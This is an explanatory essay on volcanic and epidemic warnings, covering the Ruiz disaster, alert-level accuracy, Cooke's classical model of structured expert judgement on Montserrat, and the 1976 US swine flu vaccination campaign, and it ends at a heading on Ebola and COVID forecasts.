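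On 11 September a steam eruption lasted about seven hours, and a debris flow travelled 27 kilometres down a valley. Officials then took the danger more seriously. By 7 October the national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, had drafted a hazard map that showed mud covering the whole of Armero. The accompanying report put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if Ruiz erupted. Government authorities criticised the map as too alarmist, and members of Congress complained that efforts to raise awareness might frighten the public. American researchers who later studied the disaster found no evidence that these efforts had frightened the public.

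INGEOMINAS also pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. If this meant that one in four such periods of unrest led to a large eruption, the probability was twice Tomblin's estimate for Guadeloupe. But nobody knew when an eruption might come. If the authorities had evacuated the town in September, people would have spent two months away before anything happened, without knowing whether it ever would.

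A much less disruptive precaution was to walk to higher ground once the mudflow had started. The mudflow took about two hours to reach Armero, and many residents could have made the walk in less than half an hour. A false alarm would have meant an uncomfortable night outdoors, so even a small chance of a mudflow was enough reason to go, and the town could have tolerated many false alarms. But this plan depended on a reliable way to raise the alarm and on residents who knew where to go.

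The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs what happened on 13 November. Ruiz threw out a column of ash at about three in the afternoon, and two hours later ash was falling on Armero. The regional emergency committee was holding a scheduled meeting and arranged for the police to be told. The Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation at about half past seven, but no one seems to have organised a general warning to residents. Some accounts say local radio and a priest urged people to stay calm and indoors.

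The main eruption began just after nine, during a storm that caused power cuts. The regional civil defence director tried to order an evacuation at about a quarter to ten but could not reach Armero by radio. The mud arrived after eleven. The mayor was reportedly on the radio, telling someone that there was little danger, when the mud swept him away. About 23,000 people died in Armero and other places along the rivers. The National Research Council estimated that local officials had up to an hour and three quarters to sound a general alarm. A meeting to discuss, among other things, how to warn Armero's residents was due two days later.

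*The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) blamed the disaster on "cumulative human error" rather than technology, bad luck or the size of the eruption. The government had become more active after September, but it was unwilling to accept the economic or political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm. When the volcano became active again in January 1986, the authorities moved about 15,000 people out of the valleys, but even then they took more than three hours to decide and alert the public.

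The National Research Council's account attributes Colombia's slow response to lack of local experience, fear of public panic and poor understanding of mudflows. It gives no sign that officials hesitated because of the expensive evacuation in Guadeloupe nine years earlier. Tomblin had worked on the Guadeloupe crisis too, but he was among those pressing Colombia to prepare.

### How often volcano alerts are right

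The Guadeloupe and Ruiz warnings are famous because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how reliable volcano warnings usually are. A better guide is the record of alert levels, the colours or numbers observatories use to tell the public about a volcano's level of unrest. Alert levels are not strictly forecasts, but authorities use them when deciding whether to close areas or evacuate.

Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in eleven countries raised the alert level appropriately before only 19% of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. That 19% includes eruptions for which they did not raise it to the highest level. For 39% of the eruptions they never raised it, and for another 39% they raised it only after the eruption had begun. For the rest, they raised it but lowered it again too soon.

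No eruption followed 33% of alerts, but that total includes alerts that observatories issued after an eruption had started, which could not be false alarms. The published percentages imply that no eruption followed about 58% of the remaining alerts, which is somewhat lower than the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings. Many of the alerts that no eruption followed correctly reported unrest, so they were false alarms only as predictions of an eruption.

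No one knows how many times a volcano became restless, the observatory left the alert level alone and no eruption followed. Without that number, we can't calculate a false alarm rate or a likelihood ratio from these records. Still, observatories missed eruptions or reacted too late far more often than they raised and lowered an alert too early, which suggests that many could reasonably warn sooner.

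Volcanoes that have been dormant for decades or centuries differ from those that erupt often:

| | Usually dormant, with a closed vent | Frequently active, with an open vent |
|---|---|---|
| Eruptions with an appropriate alert beforehand | 29% | 15% |
| Eruptions with no change in alert level | 22% | 43% |
| Alerts with no eruption afterwards | 42% | 28% |

Observatories were about twice as likely to give appropriate alerts before eruptions at dormant volcanoes as at other volcanoes, but more of their alerts at dormant volcanoes were not followed by an eruption. A likely reason is that magma must break through rock to reopen a closed vent. This causes strong earthquakes and other signs, but the magma often stops before reaching the surface, as it probably did in Guadeloupe.

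More recent figures from Alaska show a similar difference. *Alaska Volcano Observatory alert and forecasting timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) examined 53 eruptions from 1989 to 2017 and counted an eruption as successfully forecast if the observatory issued a formal warning before it began. Where there were working seismographs, the observatory forecast all four magmatic eruptions at volcanoes that usually stay quiet for more than 15 years, but only 3 of 16 at volcanoes that erupt more often. Without local seismographs, it forecast 2 of 32.

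Four successes out of four are encouraging but do not prove much. A forecaster who catches only 47% of eruptions would have about a 5% chance of catching four in a row. The Alaskan success rates also leave out false alarms. Even so, warnings seem to have some value even after long dormancy, if scientists have instruments in place and know from other volcanoes what the signs mean.

### When experts disagree in public

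By the end of August 1976, people in Guadeloupe had heard Brousse predict a catastrophe and Tazieff play down the danger. Both were specialists with access to much the same data. Their disagreement was evidence that the data did not settle the question, so listeners had reason to be wary of certainty from either of them.

The listener could not ignore the warning just because Tazieff and Brousse disagreed. Suppose someone thought Tazieff was nine times as likely as Brousse to be right, and took Tazieff to mean that a catastrophe was impossible and Brousse to mean that it was certain. That person should still have given a catastrophe a 10% chance. Under the earlier assumption about deaths, evacuating at that probability would have cost less than half a million dollars per life saved.

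But by the same reasoning, a single alarmed expert could get a town evacuated whenever the possible losses were large enough. Listeners therefore need a way to decide how much weight each expert deserves. Counting the experts who agree is not enough, because Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin relied on much of the same evidence when they called for the evacuation.

A disputed claim that someone can test soon is more useful to a listener. In Guadeloupe, the two sides disagreed about whether there was fresh glass, and laboratory work settled the question within about six weeks. The listener could then see who changed their mind. Allègre told the prefect that there was no fresh glass, although this weakened the case for alarm. In mid-October, a scientist who had led the institute's team on the island in September reported that a sudden major eruption had become less likely. Experts who revise their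 warnings when the evidence changes give listeners more reason to believe their next warning.

According to Komorowski and colleagues, a few opinionated experts with opposing "truths" dominated the public debate, which left many islanders with a lasting distrust of science. At Ruiz, the hazard map and several visiting scientists pointed to the same danger, and the main problem was that Armero's officials still did not grasp how serious it was.

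An international association of volcanologists later drew up guidelines for its members, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999), which cite Guadeloupe as an example of a heated dispute over how great a danger was. The guidelines recommend that scientists speak to the public with a single voice, because open bickering makes people distrust all of them. They advise visiting scientists who cannot accept the local team's view to first ask the team to present their objections alongside that view.

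A single voice could also hide disagreement that the public needs to know about. The average estimate is 40% whether every expert gives an eruption a 40% chance or half say 5% and half say 75%. An official who must decide that evening might treat the two cases alike, but the second makes it more urgent to find out why the experts disagree and whether a quick test could settle it. Newhall and colleagues partly address this by advising that a neutral spokesperson explain any serious differences that remain.

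The guidelines also tell scientists never to deliberately overstate or understate a hazard. If they choose to err on the side of safety, they should say so. They should give probabilities instead of words such as "high risk", include the worst case even if it is improbable, and revise a warning promptly when the evidence changes. Officials should not ask for zero risk, as the French president did in 1976, because eliminating the risk would mean permanently evacuating the area around every potentially active volcano. They should discuss with residents beforehand how much risk is acceptable, since people who will tolerate very little risk must expect more false alarms.

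Newhall and colleagues suggest making a joint forecast by asking each scientist for the probability of every possible outcome and combining the answers. When they wrote, scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat were already trying a formal version of this during an eruption.

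## Montserrat and the testing of experts on questions with known answers

Soufrière Hills, a volcano on the British island of Montserrat, began to erupt in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. A year earlier, Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo had suggested that volcanologists could avoid another quarrel like Guadeloupe's by using structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for collecting and combining their probabilities. Within weeks of the first explosions, the scientists on Montserrat adopted such a procedure, which had never been used in a volcanic emergency before.

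In the procedure they chose, the organisers also test the experts on questions with known answers, then give more weight to the opinions of those who do well. An expert with no track record on a hazard can therefore build one on other questions within a day.

### Advice during the eruption

More than 70 scientists and technicians took part over the first decade, according to *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006). They answered semi-confidentially, so nobody had to contradict a senior colleague in front of officials. Local technicians who watched the volcano every day contributed alongside visiting professors. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reproduces a typical question, on the probability that the next significant development within a year would be fresh lava. The joint answer was 34%, with a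 range from 6% to 66%.

Analysts put these probabilities into a computer simulation of who might be in the path of each hazard. It estimated the chance of any given number of deaths, and the yearly risk to a person living or working in each zone. Officials could compare the risk from the volcano with the risk from hurricanes and earthquakes, and see how much safer people would be if the exclusion zone extended further from the crater.

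It is hard to tell how much difference this made. In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) report that a flow of hot gas and ash killed 19 people in June 1997, when the procedure had been in use for almost two years, but they were inside the exclusion zone. Full risk assessments began that December, and the volcano killed nobody else up to 2014. By then only about 4,000 of the island's 12,000 people remained. Aspinall and Wadge can link few if any boundary changes to specific advice from their committee, because the authorities did not explain their reasoning to it and the local observatory gave separate day-to-day advice. Most changes were at least consistent with the scientists' risk estimates.

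### How the classical model works

The procedure used on Montserrat is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology. The test questions are called seed questions. Experts should not know the answers but should be able to estimate them sensibly. On Montserrat, the seed questions included what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were due to hot flows of gas and ash, and how much a well-known evacuation cost.

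For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N seed questions, the organisers work out s, the share of true answers that fell into each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch between the two as

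I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard approximation for how large such mismatches become by chance.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organisers take a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of usually 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of that range that an expert's interval i takes up, then in the simplest version

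informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The model then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter. Cooke chose the scoring so that, in the long run, experts do best by stating what they believe.

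Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, giving a low, middle and high value for each. Expert A's ranges, from low to high, each cover 30% of the background range. Expert B is very sure of every answer and gives ranges covering 10%, while expert C is cautious and gives ranges covering 70%. All three put their middle value at the centre of the background range.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
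|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 91% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.4% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 9% |

For A, the mismatch is 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, or 20, gives 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83% of the time. Six of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 550 tests. B gets the highest informativeness score for giving narrow ranges, but that score cannot make up for such bad calibration.

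Now suppose the experts must estimate the chance of a dangerous explosion in the next six months. A says 10%, B says 60% and C says 30%. (In practice each would give a range here too.) The plain average is 33%, but the weighted average is 12%. If the authorities would evacuate at anything above 20%, they would evacuate if they used the plain average but not if they used the weighted one.

The organisers must also decide how much the experts' weights can differ. On Montserrat, the most heavily weighted scientist would have counted 48,000 times as much as the least. Organisers can make the weights more even by scoring calibration as if there had been fewer seed questions. Aspinall shows that using a third of the real number reduced the ratio to 27 to 1, and he remarks that participants often find the more even weights easier to accept. In the invented example, the same adjustment would raise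 B's weight to 26% and the joint estimate to 25%, enough for an evacuation. The formulas let others inspect the procedure, but someone still has to choose this setting, and should do so before seeing which answer it gives.

### How the Montserrat forecasts turned out

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's probabilities with what the volcano did. They used the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For a single forecast it is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The skill score compares this with the score of a baseline forecast:

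skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive result means the experts beat the baseline. They did so in 84 of the 110 cases (76%), including 61 of the 75 forecasts about threats to life (81%, although the published figure is 83%). The forecasts that failed included some about important life-threatening scenarios. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for.

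This evidence is rare and useful because it concerns the questions that mattered, not the seed questions. But beating a baseline on one forecast means only that the experts' probability was closer to what happened. A forecast of 34%, for example, beats a baseline of 50% whenever the event does not occur. Aspinall and Wadge call their baseline "uninformed", so it may have been easy to beat. Many of the forecasts also concerned the same few episodes at one volcano, and the people who scored them had helped to run the process.

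The results also cannot show whether the seed questions helped, since a plain average of the same scientists' opinions might have done as well. Researchers have to compare the two ways of combining opinions to find out.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Experts often do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05. Below that score, the mismatch between an expert's probabilities and the true answers is usually considered too large to be put down to chance. Most panels had at least one or two experts who reached 0.05, but the organisers could not have known beforehand who they were.

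Performance weights can be expected to do well on the questions used to set them, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the collection. If neither method were better, the chance of a result as lopsided as 42 of 49 would be less than one in a million.

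Cooke invented the method he was testing, and some earlier comparisons were less favourable to it. Colson and Cooke describe one by Robert Clemen, who removed one seed question at a time and tried to predict its answer from the rest. Performance weights did better than a plain average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objects that this test is biased against performance weights. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses come up heads, the experts deserve equal weight. But if a tester removes one toss that came up tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted forecast does worse than a plain average every time.

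Performance weights scored better overall on the held-out questions in the 49 studies because they gave much narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Narrower ranges help someone setting a budget, but a person worried about an extreme outcome may not want the range to shrink.

In one case, six experts estimated deaths for Kuwait's reparations claim after the first Gulf War. According to Aspinall, their best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range from 18 to 400. Weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range from 16 to 54, so the expert who put the toll in the thousands had almost no influence on the result. That may have been right, but nobody could check, and the United Nations commission that heard the claim rejected the estimate as "not actual data".

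### Does tested skill carry over?

All these comparisons use some seed questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test the method on the questions of real interest, because people consult experts when the answers are unavailable. A fundamental assumption of the model, according to Aspinall, is that past performance is a guide to future performance. A critic can reasonably doubt that assumption for an event unlike any in the seed questions.

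The critic can point to a study of XMRV, a virus that some researchers believed had infected many people and might spread through donated blood. A Canadian project tested 14 specialists on 15 seed questions and then asked them how common the infection was. For this panel, performance weights scored about three times as high as equal weights on held-out questions, one of their best results in Colson and Cooke's comparison. The weighted estimate was that 1 in 279 Americans carried the virus, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500. Later laboratory work showed that XMRV was a contaminant in the samples and that the apparent infections were not real. The seed questions tested how well the specialists judged quantities in their field, but the main question presupposed that the infection existed.

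Disputes about unprecedented hazards are often about a fact that testing the experts can't settle. In Guadeloupe, a question about the cost of past evacuations might have shown that Brousse or Tazieff was overconfident, but not whether the glass in the ash was fresh.

Cooke and colleagues reply that equal weighting also makes an assumption, that differences in test scores are noise. To check this, they shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by luck. If the real experts also differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at answering seed questions, but it does not show that they are also better at judging something very different.

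A more persuasive reply is that the test measures how careful people habitually are about uncertainty, as well as what they know. Aspinall says the Montserrat questions were meant to test how people reasoned about hazards, not their scholarship. Someone whose 90% ranges miss the truth six times out of ten on familiar subjects is unlikely to become more careful on an unfamiliar one, where there is less feedback. A bad score is therefore a fairly good reason to distrust an expert's certainty about a new hazard, but a good score is a weaker reason to trust it, because a careful person can still have the wrong theory.

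A listener can also distrust B's certainty without dismissing B's warning. Suppose the listener sees an even chance that the experts' tested skill carries over to the explosion. If it does, the weighted estimate of 12% is better. If it does not, the listener has no reason to prefer any of the experts and should use the plain average of 33%. The listener's estimate should then be about 23%, which is still above the evacuation threshold.

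### What makes a seed question relevant

A seed question is relevant if doing well on it is a reason to expect better judgement on the question that matters. The closest match is a question about the same process over a similar period, whose answer will be known soon. An expert on Montserrat who can predict how far next month's flows will travel has shown more of the required skill than one who can estimate the cost of an old evacuation. The scientists there had to write their questions in a hurry, and Aspinall concedes that this kind of scoring is harder to justify for volcanoes than for weather.

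When a hazard has no record, organisers can ask experts about the steps that would lead to it. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the chance that two invasive fish would establish themselves in Lake Erie. The experts could be tested on other questions from their field, and weighting them by performance again did better than weighting them equally on questions held back from the scoring.

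A test question can be about the right subject and still not show whether an expert can judge the hazard. *Risk assessment in CCS*, a presentation on storing carbon dioxide underground, suggests asking how many of 74 planned projects would use a certain type of rock, and what a 2011 report gave as the cost of storage. An expert could answer both questions well and still have no idea whether a storage site will leak. A better question would ask for the pressure engineers will measure in a particular well next year.

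The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017) asked 70 scientists at volcano observatories questions about eruptions, phrased in several ways, and 71% gave answers that were inconsistent in some respect. A test that asks for ranges may therefore be a poor measure of how well someone gives the probability of a single event. The XMRV organisers had to drop two of their original 17 seed questions because the wording was ambiguous.

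Ten or twenty seed questions, however well chosen, are too few to test very small probabilities. If an expert gives each of many independent events a 1-in-1,000 chance, the rule of three implies that about 3,000 of them would have to be checked, and none found to have happened, before anyone could be 95% confident that the average chance was no higher. Seed questions can show that an expert who claims to be 90% sure is wrong half the time, but they cannot show whether an expert who gives a catastrophe a 1-in-1,000 chance should have said 1 in 100.

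## The swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976

In 1976, the health officials who warned the US government of an influenza pandemic (a worldwide epidemic) refused to give probabilities, unlike the scientists on Montserrat, who put theirs in writing for officials to use. President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came.

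Pandemics had happened before, but nobody had ever detected a new strain early enough to vaccinate a nation against it. In 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard academics, Neustadt and Fineberg, to reconstruct the decision to vaccinate. For *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they used official files and interviews, and tried to get at least three accounts of each meeting. Most of the people they interviewed already knew that no pandemic had come when they recalled their opinions.

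### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Martin Goldfield, the state's chief epidemiologist, bet the camp's senior doctor that the cause was influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle the bet. Several contained the flu strain common at the time. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus from four other men, including the one who had died, as swine flu.

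Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them in the United States. That virus had then almost disappeared from humans, so few people under 50 would have antibodies. The recruits seemed to have caught the new virus from each other and not from pigs. Its surface proteins differed from those of the circulating strain, and leading experts thought that such a change always led to a pandemic.

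By March the Army had confirmed 13 cases. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, although *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) puts the number at about 200. Fort Dix held 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, 2006). Investigators found no other human-to-human spread of swine flu anywhere in the world, and even at Fort Dix the ordinary flu strain had become dominant.

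### The probabilities nobody stated

On 10 March, the CDC's director, David Sencer, presented the evidence to his advisory committee on vaccines. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but no one gave a number at the meeting. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had just argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, thought one very likely. Few expected the virus to be severe, and *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that nobody there equated it with 1918.

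The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government. Within three days, Sencer wrote a memorandum to his superiors that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and listed the 1918 death toll among its opening facts. David Mathews, the health secretary, asked about the probability and was told it was "unknown". On 15 March, he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some committee members may have had in mind a 2% chance that the virus would spread and a separate 2% chance that it would be severe. The chance of both would then be 1 in 2,500. If each chance were 20%, the chance of both would still be only 4%.

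Ford also heard that a pandemic was possible but that its probability was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, would not give a figure, though he once said "one to 99". On 24 March, Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He then asked for objections, but nobody spoke, so he offered to hear any doubts in private. One expert later regretted not speaking up. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had argued most for caution, was not invited. That afternoon, Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

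Ford learned less from the show of hands than he would have from a list of probabilities. An expert who thought the chance of a pandemic was 2% and one who thought it was 20% could both have raised a hand, and Ford could not have told them apart.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) eventually collected some experts' probabilities for an economic study of the programme, using the Delphi method, a way of pooling anonymous expert estimates. Several committee members contributed a few weeks after the March meeting, as a favour to a colleague rather than as advice to the government. The study appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

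In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg explain why officials had been so reluctant to put numbers on their judgements. Doctors of that generation considered it unprofessional to do so without experimental support, especially in front of laymen, and feared that the public would misunderstand. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that numbers let people compare experts' judgements, and that two experts who give different figures have to explain the difference.

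### Making the vaccine and giving it

In his memorandum, Sencer combined two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone, and demanded an answer to both within two weeks. Only the first was that urgent. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in eggs and had to order them at once, but nobody could be vaccinated before the summer.

At the March meeting, Alexander had asked what evidence would make the government stop and store the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile the day before, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Officials also imagined the scandal if people died while vaccine sat in refrigerators. At the White House, the deputy budget director saw no reason to burden the president with a second decision.

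Officials had therefore set no point at which they would reconsider the programme, but events forced them to. In June, trials showed that single doses worked poorly in children. No new outbreak had appeared, and Sabin now wanted to store the vaccine and train volunteers to give it quickly if one appeared. CDC officials replied that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, while a pandemic could become widespread in less than two. One sceptical state health commissioner later claimed that the state could have finished in six weeks in a real emergency. Most of the advisers sided with the CDC.

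By July, the programme had stalled because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that there was no way to lower an estimate of "unknown".

An adviser who had given a numerical probability could have lowered it as evidence came in. Suppose the adviser had given a pandemic a 10% chance in March, and thought that a virus capable of causing one had an 80% chance of turning up somewhere else by July. No such virus turned up, so by Bayes' rule the estimate would have fallen to about 2%. Ford would then have had a reason to review the programme.

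Congress's General Accounting Office later recommended that the health department decide in advance when to formally re-evaluate such programmes. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to go further and publish every assumption behind each decision, including how many doses a person would need and how long vaccination would take. They would also have separated manufacture from vaccination, perhaps with vaccination starting automatically after an event such as another outbreak of a given size. If experts would not give probabilities, the next best thing was to make them answer Alexander's question before the programme started.

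### The outcome

Congress agreed in August that the government would handle any injury claims. It acted after a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. For a few days swine flu was a suspected cause, but the illness turned out to be what is now called Legionnaires' disease.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign at the CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. He was right, but the CDC had not warned the public to expect such deaths, partly because it feared discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

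In late November, a health official in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. More cases followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. By January 1977, the CDC's data suggested that vaccination had raised the risk of the syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinated people would have about 380 cases, roughly 340 more than normal, and 20 deaths. By early February, people had filed 104 claims against the government, totalling almost $11 million, up from 31 claims five weeks earlier.

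After Fort Dix, the only person known to have caught swine flu that year without a direct link to pigs was a man in Missouri.

### Was the alarm reasonable?

A historical review cited by Neustadt and Fineberg found ten definite influenza pandemics in 250 years, and ten more possible ones. That gives a base rate of 4% to 8% a year, without taking Fort Dix into account. Private estimates of 2% to 20% were therefore sensible. The idea of an eleven-year cycle was much less sensible, since the gaps between definite pandemics had ranged from 10 to 49 years.

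It was unclear how far the Fort Dix outbreak should have raised the estimated probability of a pandemic above the base rate. Reuel Stallones, another committee member, argued that a pandemic had always followed a new strain. But scientists had been able to isolate influenza viruses only since the 1930s, and had seen just two or three pandemics in that time. To calculate the likelihood ratio, they also needed to know how often a new strain infected a few hundred people and then died out. Such outbreaks could easily go unnoticed, and the one at Fort Dix was discovered because two doctors made a bet.

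The experts were right to warn of a pandemic, but wrong to let the warning turn into a forecast of another 1918. That November, Sabin similarly called the March decision justifiable but condemned the "scare tactics". CDC officials complained that others had overemphasised 1918, but the comparison was in their own first press briefing and in Sencer's memorandum. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006), Kilbourne still defended his advice as based on the available science in an unprecedented situation. The absence of a pandemic counts against his confidence that one was very likely, but hardly at all against a colleague's estimate of 10%.

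### Did the response fit the probability?

Stallones thought the choice was simple. A programme would protect the public whether or not a pandemic came, and a pandemic without one would cause avoidable deaths. This reasoning assumes vaccination has no drawbacks, so it would justify a programme at any probability above zero. Mathews came close to accepting that any chance above zero was enough. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" must at least mean more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had seemed too small to spend money on.

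A rough calculation shows why officials needed an estimate of the probability of a pandemic. Schoenbaum and colleagues estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions, and the programme's budget was $135 million. If the vaccine protected 70% of recipients, the middle of the range that experts gave, and 95% of Americans had taken it, as Cooper hoped, the programme would have paid for itself at any probability of a pandemic above about 3%. With the 19% who did take it, the threshold would have been about 17%. More people would have come forward if a pandemic had started, so the true threshold was probably somewhere in between. The experts' private estimates of the probability covered almost exactly the same range, so whether the programme was worth the money depended on which estimate was right, and officials declined to discuss the probability.

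Schoenbaum and colleagues found that at a 10% probability of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59% accepted. Little more than a quarter of adults accepted the vaccine.

The programme looks better if one counts lives. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If swine flu had been as deadly, and the vaccine had prevented deaths as well as it prevented infections, vaccinating 40 million people in advance would have saved about 8,000 lives. The side effect killed perhaps 20. By this measure, it was worth vaccinating in October if the chance of a pandemic was still above 1 in 400. If waiting for a second outbreak would still have saved half as many lives, the chance had to be above 1 in 200. The side effect alone therefore does not prove that the programme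 was a mistake, but nobody knew how rare it would be until millions of people had been vaccinated. One CDC official also blamed the campaign for a rise in measles, because it had taken staff and money from other work.

By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and the chance of one may well have been below 1 in 200. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that vaccinating everyone without clearer evidence of danger was a mistake, although they accepted that manufacturers could start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer strain. The case for deciding separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it is stronger than the case against vaccination. Committing in March to vaccinate protected nobody sooner, and it meant that the decision could not draw on several months of further evidence.

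Other governments did less on the same evidence. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canada aimed to vaccinate about half its people, leaving out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65.

### Did the episode damage trust?

Journalists, doctors and politicians in Washington soon remembered the programme as a fiasco. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press regarded as above suspicion, and had now "lost its innocence". Drawing on interviews with people close to the events, Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine.

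They had far less evidence about the general public. They guessed that the overall effect was small, because millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but admitted that nobody had good information. They did not measure whether people who lived through the campaign were less willing to be vaccinated afterwards.

Figures from the campaign do not show a collapse of trust. In August, 53% of Americans told Gallup that they intended to be vaccinated. That share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths, but weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million at the time of that scare to 6.4 million in mid-November. They had already fallen to 2.3 million by the second week of December, when news of the paralysis cases was just coming out. More than half of unvaccinated New Yorkers polled in November said they thought vaccination was unnecessary. When the Missouri case became public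 a few days later, vaccinations increased in New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut. Many people seem to have gone unvaccinated because they saw no sign of the disease, and some seem to have sought the vaccine once a case was reported.

The appearance of unanimity did more harm among journalists. While Ford was announcing that the experts agreed, CDC scientists were privately telling CBS News that the evidence did not justify vaccinating everyone. CBS reporters concluded that the programme must be political, and some never changed their minds. Neustadt and Fineberg found no evidence of a political motive. They thought the CDC would have kept more of its credibility if Sencer had been candid about the uncertainties and had at first asked only for a decision to make the vaccine.

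## Forecasts of Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

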